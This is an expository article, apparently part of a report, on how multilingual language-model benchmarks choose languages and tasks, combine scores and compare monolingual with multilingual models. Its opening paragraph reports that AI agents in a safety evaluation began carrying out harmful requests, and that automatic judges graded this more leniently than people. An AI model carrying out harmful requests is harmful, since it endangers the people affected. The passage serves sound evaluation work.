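Agents' actions are harder to grade than answers. In some tasks, an agent began to carry out a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question. The human annotators counted this as a failure, but some judges counted it as a pass. The annotators worked from sheets without the judges' verdicts, a change they had requested after the first exercise. If seeing the verdicts had influenced them before, the earlier disagreement rates were too low.

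Translation also caused new problems because the tools were computer code. Translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, which made the tool fail. When this stopped an agent from completing a harmful task, the failure was not evidence that the agent was safe.

The two automatic judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter. Applying the same correction for leniency to every language would therefore make the Mandarin scores less accurate.

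## How should languages and tasks be chosen, and scores combined?

To call one model "the best multilingual model," someone has to choose the languages and tasks and decide how much each score counts toward a single overall score. Other reasonable choices can put a different model first.

### Which languages have tests at all

The 51 recent benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined cover 219 languages. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 of the 242 datasets, but 48 languages appear in only one. (Uppadhyay and colleagues give the share of such languages as 36%, but 48 out of 219 is 22%.) If a language's only dataset contains bad translations, no other dataset can expose the problem.

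The range of tasks is just as uneven. The ten languages with the most resources have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 with the fewest typically have tests for one to three. In the lowest group, translation and text classification make up more than half of all tests, so the evidence that a model supports one of these languages may be its ability to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

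Developers leave much of this material unused. Of 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, 35% included no multilingual test results. Across all 23, developers reported results for only about 7% of possible model-dataset pairs, so there are few scores to compare.

Of the 219 languages, 38% are Indo-European, and most use the Latin script. An average score over German, Swedish, Polish and Spanish supports a claim about well-resourced European languages, but it is weak evidence of performance on Khmer, which has a different script, a different grammar and far less text on the web.

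### Choosing languages that differ

Researchers often defend their choice of languages as "typologically diverse". Typology is the study of how languages differ in structure. Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024), in *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, read 110 papers that made this claim and found no shared definition. The papers used a median of 11 languages, and the most common were English, German, Russian and Finnish. No language from the Americas appeared in more than ten papers, and one paper used the term for a set consisting of English, French and Spanish.

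The same survey shows how an unbalanced set of languages can inflate a model's average score. mBERT's average accuracy on the 15 languages of XNLI is 66.5%. It averages 68.6% on the twelve that build word forms mainly with suffixes and 62.6% on the two that use few prefixes or suffixes, and it scores 49.3% on the one that leans towards prefixes. If each group counts equally, the average drops to 60.2%. Averaging by group also lowered most of the scores in XTREME-R, the collection of tests Ploeger and colleagues analysed, although a few rose.

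The lower figure is no more accurate. It gives one language a third of the weight, and mBERT may do badly on that language because it saw little text in it, regardless of its grammar. It is clearer that XTREME-R contains no strongly prefixing language, so it provides no evidence about that type.

Many researchers try to get diversity by picking languages from different families. Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, checked this shortcut against Grambank, a database of the grammar of 2,467 language varieties. For 32% of the languages, the grammatically closest language belonged to another family. They therefore propose choosing by grammar directly. Their method turns each language into 209 yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether it has articles, and measures how far apart two languages are:

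distance = √[(209 / answers known for both languages) × answers that differ]

The first factor makes up for gaps in the database. Both versions start with the language that is farthest from all the others, then add the one farthest from it. MaxSum then keeps adding the language with the largest total distance to those already chosen, which favours extreme cases. MaxMin instead keeps adding the language whose nearest neighbour in the set is farthest away, which avoids near-duplicates.

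They tested the result on Taxi1500, where a model sorts Bible verses into six topics. Taxi1500 covers 1,506 of the Grambank languages, so they could compare the average score over 20 chosen languages with the average over all 1,506. In the table, a genus is a group of closely related languages, such as the Germanic languages.

| Model | 20 languages most used in research | 20 at random | 20 at random, spread over genera | MaxSum | MaxMin | All 1,506 |
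|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 39.7 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| XLM-R (large) | 59.7 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 5.9 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Glot500-m | 54.6 | 16.8 | 12.9 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 14.4 |

Testing on the usual languages overstates the overall average three to six times. Ploeger and colleagues take this as support for sampling by grammar, but the table doesn't show that grammar is what matters. Choosing languages at random also comes close to the overall average, and spreading the random choice over genera is the best method for XLM-R. (The random columns are averages of ten draws, and one draw can easily be off by 3 points.) The usual languages stand out mainly because they have the most training text. Guessing among six topics would be right about 17% of the time, so the overall averages mostly reflect these models' inability to read most of the languages.

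Sampling by grammar also gives the same set of languages every time and includes rare structures that a random draw may miss. It suggests how many languages are enough, since the share of grammatical features covered levels off at about 20 languages. A developer whose customers all live in the European Union doesn't need a worldwide sample, but should then claim only that the model works for EU languages.

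### Picking tasks that carry signal

Some tests can't separate a good model from a bad one, and including them only adds noise. For HPLT-e, their test suite for nine European languages, Oepen and colleagues assembled 127 tasks and chose which to keep based on how models behaved during training. They wrote or collected three to seven prompts per task and tested each model after every billion tokens of training. Their criteria extend those of FineTasks, a selection method from the team that built the FineWeb datasets.

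| Criterion | What a good task shows |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Scores rise as training goes on |
| Stability | Scores do not jump about between checkpoints |
| Non-randomness | The final score is clearly better than guessing |
| Ranking consistency | The models keep the same order from checkpoint to checkpoint |
| Low noise | The final score is high compared with its variation across prompts |
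| Low prompt sensitivity | Different prompts give similar scores |
| No prompt lottery | The best prompt stays the best |

Only 26 tasks, in seven languages, passed the filter. No Basque or Galician task did, perhaps because the tests were too hard for models of this size. Whether a task passes therefore depends on the models used to test it. If a 2-billion-parameter model can only guess on a demanding Basque exam, the exam may still be an excellent test for a model a hundred times larger. The filter also makes the evaluation less fair, because it removes the smaller languages first and the final average then reflects the bigger ones.

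Oepen and colleagues report each model's score with its best prompt. This prevents one poor prompt from lowering a model's score, but the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, and the excess grows with the number of prompts. Suppose a model averages 50% and its scores across prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points. Its best score will average about 51.7% with three prompts and 52.7% with seven. A model that averages 49% but varies more across prompts could thus beat a steadier one that averages 50%. Users also don't know the best prompt in advance. The criteria on prompt sensitivity limit the bias, and choosing the prompt on separate questions or reporting the median score would avoid most of it.

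Test scores also become less informative when models have seen the questions in training. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked for this by rewording each question nine times and testing whether seven recent models did better on the original. The results suggested prior exposure in 68% of model-language pairs for PAWS-X, an older paraphrase test, 45% for MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, and 1% for INCLUDE, which has newer exam questions. A language model did the rewording, so the check is probably least reliable in languages with little available text.

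### One set of scores, two winners

Suppose two models take the same kind of multiple-choice test in three languages. Model A scores 90%, 60% and 60%, and model B scores 78%, 66% and 63%.

| Way of combining | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 70 | 69 | A |
| Languages won | 1 | 2 | B |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.67 | 1.33 | B |
| Min-max scaling between the models | 0.33 | 0.67 | B |
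| Scaling from chance (25%) to 100% | 0.600 | 0.587 | A |
| Lowest score | 60 | 63 | B |

When scores are averaged, A's 12-point lead in the first language outweighs its two smaller defeats. Ranks don't reflect the size of any lead. Min-max scaling gives the best model in each language 1 and the worst 0, with the rest in between, so with only two models it is the same as counting wins.

Under min-max scaling, the order of A and B can also depend on which other models are included. If a model C that scores 76%, 20% and 20% is added, B's 78% in the first language is now close to the bottom of the range, while A's 60% in the other two is close to the top. A then leads by 0.93 to 0.71, although neither model's percentages have changed.

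Oepen and colleagues avoid this by scaling each score between the score for guessing and the highest possible score, neither of which depends on the other models. This ranks models in the same order as the plain mean when guessing scores the same on every test, as here, but the order can change when it doesn't. If the tests in the second and third languages had two options per question, so that guessing scored 50%, B would lead by 0.429 to 0.422, because each point on those tests would be a larger share of the range between guessing and a perfect score.

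They also average in two steps, first within each category of task and then across categories, so that a language with five reading tests and one sentiment test doesn't get a score that mostly reflects reading. To combine languages, they compared the mean, the average rank and Borda's count, which gives a model points for each rival it beats. They used these methods to compare four training datasets through the models trained on them. MADLAD-400 came first and HPLT 3.0 second by every method. HPLT 2.0 and FineWeb were about level on the mean, but HPLT 2.0 was slightly ahead on average rank and FineWeb was ahead on Borda's count. When the order of two models depends on the formula, it is sensible to report a tie.

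Any formula for combining scores favors some users over others. A developer who promises every customer a minimum standard should compare the models' lowest scores and choose B. If most customers speak the first language, A is the better choice.

### Noise in the rankings

Even A's one-point lead on the mean may be due to chance. With 1,000 questions per language, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, or somewhat less if the two models tend to miss the same questions. That figure accounts only for which questions happened to be on the test. If the three languages stand for languages in general, which languages were included matters too. A's leads in the three languages were +12, −6 and −3 points, so the standard error of the average lead is about 5.6 points. Reducing this error would take more languages, not more questions.

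EuroEval, a public leaderboard for European languages, accounts for statistical uncertainty in its ranking. It tests each model ten times on every dataset, drawing a new random sample of the questions each time, and computes a 95% confidence interval from the results. The best model on a dataset gets a rank score of 1. Models that are not significantly worse get the same score, so chance differences between nearly equal models don't affect their ranking. A significantly worse model gets a higher (worse) score, which increases with the gap. The leaderboard then averages these rank scores. The scores still depend on which models and datasets the leaderboard includes.

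Confidence intervals also need to account for results that are not independent. *M-GATE* tested 53 models in 82 configurations, since many models can run with more or less reasoning. Configurations of one model tend to behave alike, so the paper resampled whole models when computing intervals for correlations. Related languages are not independent either, so it repeated one analysis with whole language families as the unit.

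Item response theory, the statistics behind many school exams, offers a way to compare test takers who answered different questions. It estimates an ability θ for each test taker and a difficulty b for each question from all the answers together. In the simplest version,

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

where σ converts the difference into a probability, which is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. PISA, the international study of 15-year-olds, uses models of this family to put pupils who took the test in different languages on one scale. That works because the language versions share questions, and the analysts look for questions that translation made harder or easier. The formula with which Thellmann and colleagues estimated the cost of translation errors is a relative of this approach.

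The method cannot link a Finnish exam to a Korean one if they share no questions. Giving both to the same model doesn't help, because treating its ability as fixed would assume that it is equally good at both languages, which is what the comparison is meant to test.

### Substitutes for missing tests

#### Translation quality

Far more languages have parallel text than have benchmarks for other tasks, so in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether the quality of a model's translations predicts its scores on those tasks. They had fourteen models translate English sentences into other languages, scored the results against human translations with seven automatic metrics, and correlated these scores with the models' scores on nine benchmarks.

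For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the median correlation was 0.91 with xCOMET, a measure trained to imitate human ratings, and 0.79 with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. The correlation was weaker for some benchmarks, with medians of 0.72 for MGSM and 0.62 for INCLUDE. A few of the correlations are based on only three languages.

These correlations are across languages within one model, so if Phi-4 translates into Spanish better than into Yoruba, it will probably also read Spanish better than Yoruba. They do not show whether Phi-4 or a rival is better at Yoruba, which is what someone choosing a model wants to know.

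Translation and reading may also be correlated only because both depend on training text. In the *M-GATE* results, a language's share of a large web crawl (on a logarithmic scale) had a correlation of 0.86 with translation quality averaged over all the models, so that share predicts much of the pattern without running a model. The tests themselves may also raise the correlations. One of the highest, 0.97, is with a machine-translated HellaSwag, which is likely to be worst in the languages that software translates badly. INCLUDE, which uses untranslated exam questions, gave the lowest median correlation.

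Issaka and colleagues recommend translation as a first screening, followed by proper tests. The evidence supports this for finding the languages in which a given model is likely to fail.

#### There and back again

Scoring a translation normally requires a human reference or a judge who knows the language. Round-trip translation needs neither, because the model translates an English text into another language and then back, and a judge compares the two English texts.

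Skorobogat and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and user ratings on LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, compared with −0.26 for INCLUDE. Both figures cover the same six variants of three models, and with only six, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours. The result is unlikely to be pure chance (p = 0.008), but the round trips went through only seven languages, all with plenty of text, so it doesn't show that round trips predict user ratings in languages with little text, such as Amharic.

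*Lost in Translation* sends 200 texts through eight chains of four languages each before returning them to English. The score is the percentage of texts that come back with a quality rating of at least 80 out of 100. On the chains of well-resourced languages, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.0 and the larger Qwen3 model, without reasoning, scored 67.7. On the two chains with poorly resourced languages, they scored 59.2 and 0.2. A multiple-choice test would hardly reveal such a drop, because guessing alone earns some marks. But one of those two chains runs through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani, and readers can't tell from a low score which step lost the meaning.

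Round-trip translation has known weaknesses. Clumsy or impolite wording in the intermediate language can disappear when the text is translated back, and early translation systems could pass by copying the English. Skorobogat and colleagues built another set of 60 hard sentences, with idioms, ambiguous words and shifts of register. Models ranked much as they did on the main benchmark, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 depending on the type of text. They count this as proof of robustness. However, both sets use round trips, so a flaw in that method would affect both in the same way, and someone would have to read the intermediate translations to find it.

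### When the task decides the ranking

*M-GATE*, from the translation company RWS, combines round trips with a very different task. In the round trips, 100 English sentences are translated into each of 29 languages and back, and three language models rate how much of the meaning survived. On 300 of these pairs, the models' average rating correlated at 0.78 with the average from three professional linguists. The linguists saw only the English, so this tests the ratings but not whether the round-trip method misses errors. All languages share the same source sentences, so the scores are comparable across languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, Portuguese averaged 0.89 and Fijian 0.29.

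In the grammar task, the model reads single sentences and answers whether each contains an error. One Finnish example wrongly uses *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand" instead of *Thaimaahan*. Linguists wrote 100 sentences for each of 30 languages, half of them correct. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judgement and 0 for guessing or always giving the same answer. Scores are comparable only within a language, because each language has its own sentences and their difficulty isn't measured on a common scale.

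A different model led on each task. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort had the best translation score, 0.82, but scored only 0.18 on grammar. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best grammar score, 0.36, which corresponds to about 68% correct answers. The Mistral models were among the weakest at translation but in the upper half on grammar. Across all configurations, the correlation between the two scores was 0.56.

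Turning on reasoning improved translation in all 27 comparisons, but it can lower accuracy on grammar. For Grok 4.20, it raised the translation score by 0.085 and cut grammar accuracy from 60% to 49%.

The grammar ranking depends partly on how the researchers chose the sentences. They kept only those that at least two of five mid-range models got wrong, then took the hardest. This puts those five models and their relatives at a disadvantage. When the researchers left out the sentences that a family's own model had helped to select, Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the other models, and those of DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07. Google's and OpenAI's scores hardly changed, so the order at the top seems sound. On sentences not chosen for difficulty, models scored between 0.68 and 0.94.

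The researchers publish the two scores separately and advise against drawing conclusions from differences in grammar score smaller than 0.05. Both overall scores are averages over languages, so someone building a Finnish proofreading tool should look up the grammar scores for Finnish.

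## Do language-specific models still have an advantage?

FinBERT beat multilingual BERT by 5.7 points in Finnish parsing, but those models date from 2018 and 2019, and developers have since trained stronger models of both kinds. In the newest results, small language-specific models still lead in grammar, especially in languages with little text. Among large chat models, those specialised for a language have no reliable lead.

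### Small encoders

Oepen and colleagues compared their monolingual HPLT 3.0 encoders with XLM-R and with mmBERT, a multilingual encoder from 2025. The HPLT encoders use the GPT-BERT design and learn both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word. All the models were evaluated on the same tests, but they differ in training text, tokenizer and design, so the number of languages is only one possible reason for a gap. The table shows parsing accuracy (LAS) and the share of MultiBLiMP sentence pairs on which the model scored the grammatical version higher.

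| Language | Parsing: XLM-R | mmBERT | HPLT 3.0 | MultiBLiMP: XLM-R | mmBERT | HPLT 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.6 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 96.1 |
| German | 87.1 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| Finnish | 93.0 | 93.1 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| Turkish | 73.0 | 73.6 | 74.9 | 91.0 | 90.5 | 98.0 |
| Welsh | 82.8 | 83.2 | 83.6 | 87.6 | 86.8 | 99.6 |
| Armenian | 85.3 | 84.6 | 87.7 | 98.5 | – | 99.6 |
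| Georgian | 80.9 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 89.7 | – | 95.1 |

In parsing, monolingual encoders beat XLM-R, mmBERT and the old mBERT in 38 of 45 languages, but their median lead over the best of the three was only 0.4 points. In Finnish, mBERT was 3.8 points behind the monolingual model and the newer mmBERT was 0.9 behind, so mmBERT closed about three quarters of the gap. In part-of-speech tagging, most differences were below one point.

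The multilingual models did better at finding names, where the best of the three beat the HPLT 3.0 encoder in 34 of 48 languages. The best was often mBERT, perhaps because the test sentences come from Wikipedia, mBERT's only training text. Using the best of three scores also favours the multilingual models, since chance is likely to raise one of them. However, the previous generation of monolingual HPLT encoders, which have a conventional BERT design, outscored the multilingual models at this task in most languages. A few scores evidently come from failed runs, such as mBERT's 2.2 for English, where XLM-R scored 81.1.

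The monolingual advantage is clearest in grammar. The HPLT 3.0 encoders scored higher than XLM-R and mmBERT in 39 of 41 languages, all but English and Swedish. The lead is negligible in German and 12 points in Welsh. In Northern Kurdish, the monolingual encoder scored 98.7% and mmBERT 84.2%. (For Norwegian, which MultiBLiMP lacks, Oepen and colleagues used a similar test made from learners' mistakes.)

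mmBERT has no MultiBLiMP scores for Armenian and Georgian because its tokenizer splits them into so many tokens that the test ran out of memory. An average over the remaining languages therefore leaves out two that its tokenizer serves especially badly.

Monolingual training cannot fully explain the lead in grammar. The previous HPLT encoders were also monolingual, but they scored 79.4% in Russian and 75.7% in Spanish, while the multilingual XLM-R scored 97.3% and 96.3%. The new HPLT encoders scored 99.2% and 98.0%. The improvement from changing the design and training text is larger than most gaps between monolingual and multilingual models.

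### Small generative models

A GPT-BERT model can also run as a generative model. When run this way, the HPLT 3.0 models beat Goldfish in 31 of the 41 languages and tied in four. Goldfish stayed ahead in Albanian, Basque, Faroese, Galician, Icelandic and Irish. The Irish test has only 28 questions, so the gap there (92.9% against 82.1%) is a difference of three questions.

Both families are monolingual, so their differences come from training text, size and design. Scores also depend on how a model is tested. With the same parameters, the Hebrew HPLT model scored 95.9% as an encoder, which sees the words on both sides of a gap, and 87.3% as a generative model. Comparing one model's encoder score with another's generative score would therefore be misleading.

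The third HPLT family consists of monolingual models with about 275 million parameters each. They follow Google's T5 design, which pairs an encoder with a component that writes text. On MultiBLiMP they averaged 93.5%, against 86.8% for the standard version of mT5, Google's multilingual model of the same type, and 91.4% for its largest version, which has 13 billion parameters. The largest mT5 scored higher than the HPLT models in English, French, German, Spanish and Russian, but 9.5 points lower in Finnish and 11.6 points lower in Estonian. Its size evidently made up for sharing parameters across languages only where mT5 had plenty of training text.

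The monolingual T5 models also averaged 90.5 for finding names, compared with 78.8 for mT5. The mT5 average includes two scores that look like failed runs, 1.8 in Finnish and 4.0 in Luxembourgish. Leaving them out would raise it by about three points, still well below the monolingual average.

One of these models, a Bosnian T5, shows how a "language-specific" label can mislead. Oepen and colleagues trained it before discovering that their Bosnian text contained Serbian. It still scored 92.2% on MultiBLiMP, because the benchmark uses the same sentences for Bosnian and Croatian and does not test the features that distinguish the standard languages. The team left Bosnian, Croatian and Asturian out of the GPT-BERT family.

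### How much room do large general models leave?

In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) ran MultiBLiMP on six families of large multilingual models in 101 languages. They grouped the languages by how much text each has in a public web crawl, because none of the developers has released its training data. The table shows average accuracy for Google's Gemma 4 31B before and after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Guessing would give 50%.

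| Tokens in the web crawl | Languages | Pretrained only | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion | 7 | 98.9% | 91.8% |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 97.8% | 87.0% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 88.2% | 77.0% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 68.6% | 61.1% |

In the 45 languages with the most text, the pretrained model makes so few errors that a language-specific one could gain at most a few points on this test. There is more room for improvement in the next 20 languages, where Gemma averages 88.2%. The HPLT generative model scored 97.9% in Welsh, which is one of these 20, but Gemma's figure is an average for the group, not a Welsh score. The group with the least text includes ancient languages such as Gothic and Hittite, for which nobody could collect enough text to train a model in the usual way.

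Post-training lowered the scores of all six families. The chat versions received the sentences in their usual chat format, which may explain part of the drop. Scores also depended on the wording before the test sentence. When Chen and Jumelet put a short statement in front, such as "This is a sentence in German" in German, the pretrained Gemma's average over all languages rose from 85.6% to 88.4%. Without such a hint, a language-specific model has an advantage because a multilingual model must first identify the language.

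### Specialised models for Indian languages

Grammar tests are a poor measure of whether a chat model is useful. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by NVIDIA and the research group AI4Bharat, compares ten openly available chat models on mathematics, knowledge, code, translation and conversation in Indian languages. Three, from the companies Sarvam and Gnani, specialise in these languages. The paper runs all ten on the same tests with the same program, but the models differ in training text, post-training and size.

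| Model | Specialised | Indian exams | Translated mathematics | Following instructions | Usefulness in chat | Translation into Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | no | 87.6 | 97.8 | 85.0 | 77.6 | 58.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | no | 85.6 | 97.3 | 83.3 | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | no | 87.2 | 95.2 | 85.3 | 65.3 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | no | 78.7 | 92.2 | 66.7 | 31.4 | 10.8 |
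| Gnani 30B | yes | 80.0 | 92.3 | 50.3 | 22.9 | 17.0 |
| Sarvam 30B | yes | 74.7 | 95.5 | 45.5 | 63.1 | 2.8 |
| Sarvam 105B | yes | 84.4 | 96.5 | 82.9 | 83.0 | 81.5 |

The first three columns of scores are percentages correct, and a model judge gave the scores in the other two. Sarvam's large model scored highest of the ten models in chat and in translation into Indian languages. But at about 30 billion parameters, the general models from Google and Meta beat both Indian models on nearly everything, including MILU 1.5, a set of questions from Indian exams on which one would expect a specialised model to do better.

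Models with equal parameter counts can need different amounts of compute to run. Gemma 4 31B uses all its parameters for every token, while Qwen3 30B uses about 3 billion. Gemma 4 26B uses 3.8 billion and still scored higher on the Indian exams than any specialised model, so the 31B model's dense design does not explain Google's lead.

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat conclude that the specialised models are competitive on selected tasks but not consistently better. NVIDIA has an interest in the results because three of the ten models are its own. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which judged the chat replies, comes from the same company as Gemma, but any bias towards Gemma's style did not stop Sarvam from ranking first in usefulness.

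All ten models tested on MILU 1.5 scored higher in English than their average across the Indian languages. The gaps between Indian languages depended on the task. The strongest models' scores varied by about 3 points across twelve languages on translated mathematics, but by 8.5 to 11.6 points on instruction following. The translated test also showed little of the difference between models, since all seven in the table scored above 92% on it while their chat scores ranged from 22.9 to 83.0.

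MILU's exam questions needed cleaning even though they were not translated from an English benchmark. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat removed more than 3,500 items from the original version, mostly because part of the question was missing. Three models scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the cleaned version.

#### Specialising a general model

In a more controlled experiment from the same study, the researchers trained one pretrained model further on 100 billion tokens, 45% of them in Indian languages. Its score on the original MILU rose from 44.4% to 64.5%, nearly matching the 64.7% of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma. On translated school mathematics, it rose from 40.4% to 75.7%, passing Gemma's 61.9%. When the researchers replaced their machine-translated text with text that was already public, the model scored 63.2% on MILU and 67.7% on the mathematics.

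Specialising in this way reduced English ability only slightly. In another set of runs, where 10% to 30% of the training was in Indian languages, six of twelve English scores fell at every share, by at most 2.6 points, and one coding score rose by more than 11 points. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

Starting from the same model makes the cause of the gains much clearer, since the training text is what changed. The comparison shows that extra text in a language helps that language a great deal, but not that a model benefits from lacking other languages. This agrees with ATLAS, in which training from scratch was worthwhile only for languages with far more text than most have.

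### National and European models

Italian developers built Minerva, Polish developers built Bielik, and European projects produced EuroLLM, Apertus and Salamandra, which cover many languages. Comparisons between the assistant versions of such models and a general model reflect differences in post-training as well as pretraining.

Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Multi-SFT*. They took three sizes each of three pretrained models: EuroLLM, the English-centred OLMo 2, and Qwen3, whose developers concentrated on English and Chinese. They fine-tuned all nine on the same 502,818 examples of requests and replies in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, then compared the results with the developers' own assistant versions.

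The new versions averaged higher on the multilingual tests for six of the nine models, including every EuroLLM and Qwen3 model. The largest gain was 15.9 points, for Qwen3 14B. Baiamonte and colleagues compared the Qwen3 versions with reasoning turned off, which may put the official version at a disadvantage if its developers tuned it for reasoning. They were also evaluating their own training data. But a gain of this size from the last stage of training is larger than many differences between model families, so a few hundred thousand examples at that stage may explain why a regional assistant beats or loses to Qwen3.

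Comparing EuroLLM with Qwen3 at the same size, after the same fine-tuning, would test whether European pretraining helps. Very small models are poorly suited to this test. After the shared fine-tuning, the smallest EuroLLM (1.7 billion parameters) scored 23.4% on Belebele and 24.5% on a translated MMLU, while guessing would give 25% on both.

### How far behind English are the leading models?

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multilingual support* gives its current models' Global-MMLU scores in 14 languages besides English, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. Fable 5.2 is the strongest of these models and Haiku 5.5 is the weakest.

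| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| German | 99.5% | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 98.6% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 98.3% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 96.3% | 87.0% |

If Fable 5.2 hypothetically answered 95% of the English questions correctly, it would answer about 93.6% correctly in Yoruba. An earlier edition of Anthropic's table gave Yoruba scores of 80.3% for Opus 4.1 and 52.7% for Haiku 4.5. That edition used a different translation of MMLU, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly, but it is far too large to be caused by the change of test.

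These figures are a best case. Anthropic ran the models at their highest reasoning effort, and customers who pay for less reasoning may see larger gaps. Anthropic also excluded questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer, which made up as much as 1.7% of the questions for a given score. That share is larger than the gap between English and any other language for Fable 5.2, so the order of Spanish, German and Hindi in that column means little.

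MMLU also has little room left to show a gap. Its questions are multiple choice with four options, the model does not have to write in Yoruba, and strong models answer nearly all the questions they can in any language. Other tests still show large differences, such as the low round-trip translation scores for Fijian in *M-GATE* and the commercial models' weaker results on local questions in INCLUDE-2.0. A leading model can answer textbook questions in Hindi nearly as well as in English, but the Anthropic figures don't show that it can write letters in Fijian nearly as well.

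Google reports that Gemma 4 31B scores 88.4% on MMMLU, another translated version of MMLU. Without an English score from the same test, this result can't be used to measure a gap between English and other languages.

### Is English always the best language?

Scoring models relative to English assumes that they perform best in English. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, using short comprehension questions in 12 languages. One item states that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. They adapted the items from English, put them to GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 40 times per language, and gave them to 40 native speakers of each language.

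| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Catalan | 94% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Turkish | 96% | 78% | 85% | 88% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

None of the models did best in English. It ranked sixth of the twelve languages for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. For Grok-3, English was among the top five languages, which did not differ significantly from one another. GPT-4o did 10 points better in Catalan than in English, even though Catalan has far fewer speakers.

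The human scores make this more convincing than a comparison of models alone, because people did not find the Spanish questions much easier. The Spanish questions could still be slightly easier, since people scored close to perfect in every language and a small drop in difficulty would hardly raise their scores. A translation that marks more clearly who did what to whom might also help a model that misreads the English passive.

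Moskvina and colleagues also found that languages closer to Spanish had higher accuracy in all three models, while closeness to English mattered less or was even associated with lower accuracy. They chose Spanish as the reference partly because it had scored highest, which makes some of this effect unavoidable. Their regression counts every answer as a separate data point, although only 12 languages vary in distance and three of those are Romance languages. The finding therefore describes this set of languages better than it explains how the models work.

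The models are also older than those in Anthropic's table, so newer models may not share their weakness in Japanese. Either way, a model can do worse in English than in Spanish on a given task, in which case a score of "98% of English" would not show near-perfect performance.

### Reasons that scores do not settle

#### Cost and size

A monolingual T5 with 275 million parameters can run on modest hardware, while the largest mT5 has about 47 times as many parameters and did worse on grammar on average. For a narrow task like finding names in Finnish news, a small model may be good enough and much cheaper than a chat assistant. Universities can also afford to train language-specific models. Oepen and colleagues trained each of their 2.15-billion-parameter generative reference models in about 3,000 GPU hours.

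Small models have less of an advantage when the work varies. A school that wants one tool for essays, mathematics and translation would need several specialised models or one large general one.

#### Local knowledge

A model trained on text in a language may still lack facts about the place where people speak it. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat built their 2.8-trillion-token corpus by translating English documents, and they acknowledge that translation cannot supply facts missing from the English source. A model trained on this corpus could write good Tamil but be poor at answering questions about Tamil Nadu. The missing facts would have to come from local newspapers, textbooks and public records, which a general model can also train on.

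Many people in India type their languages in Latin letters, and the researchers tested how models handle this in Malayalam. A model trained with native-script Malayalam answered 30.1% of school mathematics problems correctly when the questions were in Latin letters. A model whose training included romanised Malayalam answered 73.1% correctly, ahead of the 26-billion-parameter Gemma at 63.5%. The two training mixtures differed in other ways too, but the 43-point gap makes the script the likely cause. Developers who know how their users write can prepare for this problem, which a general test in the official script would miss.

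#### Openness and control

A public body may prefer a model whose training text it can inspect, even if that model scores slightly lower. Oepen and colleagues released their data, code and intermediate versions of the models, so others can check what the models were trained on and whether that included the test questions. None of the developers in Chen and Jumelet's study has released its training data.

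A regional model is not necessarily open. Baiamonte and colleagues examined the fine-tuning data of three European projects. Apertus released all of its data under permissive licences, EuroLLM did so in part, and Salamandra did not. All three used some text from proprietary models, whose terms forbid using it to train competitors. When the researchers looked for usable data, they rejected 45 of 59 datasets because of their licences or origin. They have a reason to stress these problems, since their own collection avoids them, but the terms of service are still a legal risk for a company that wants to sell a model.

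Separate models also let each community decide when and how to update its own. The usual drawback is that a monolingual model cannot draw on what another has learned. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found a possible way around this. They compared the internal representations of Goldfish models for nine languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.78 for sentences that were translations of each other and 0.17 for mismatched sentences, although the models shared no parameters, vocabulary or training text.

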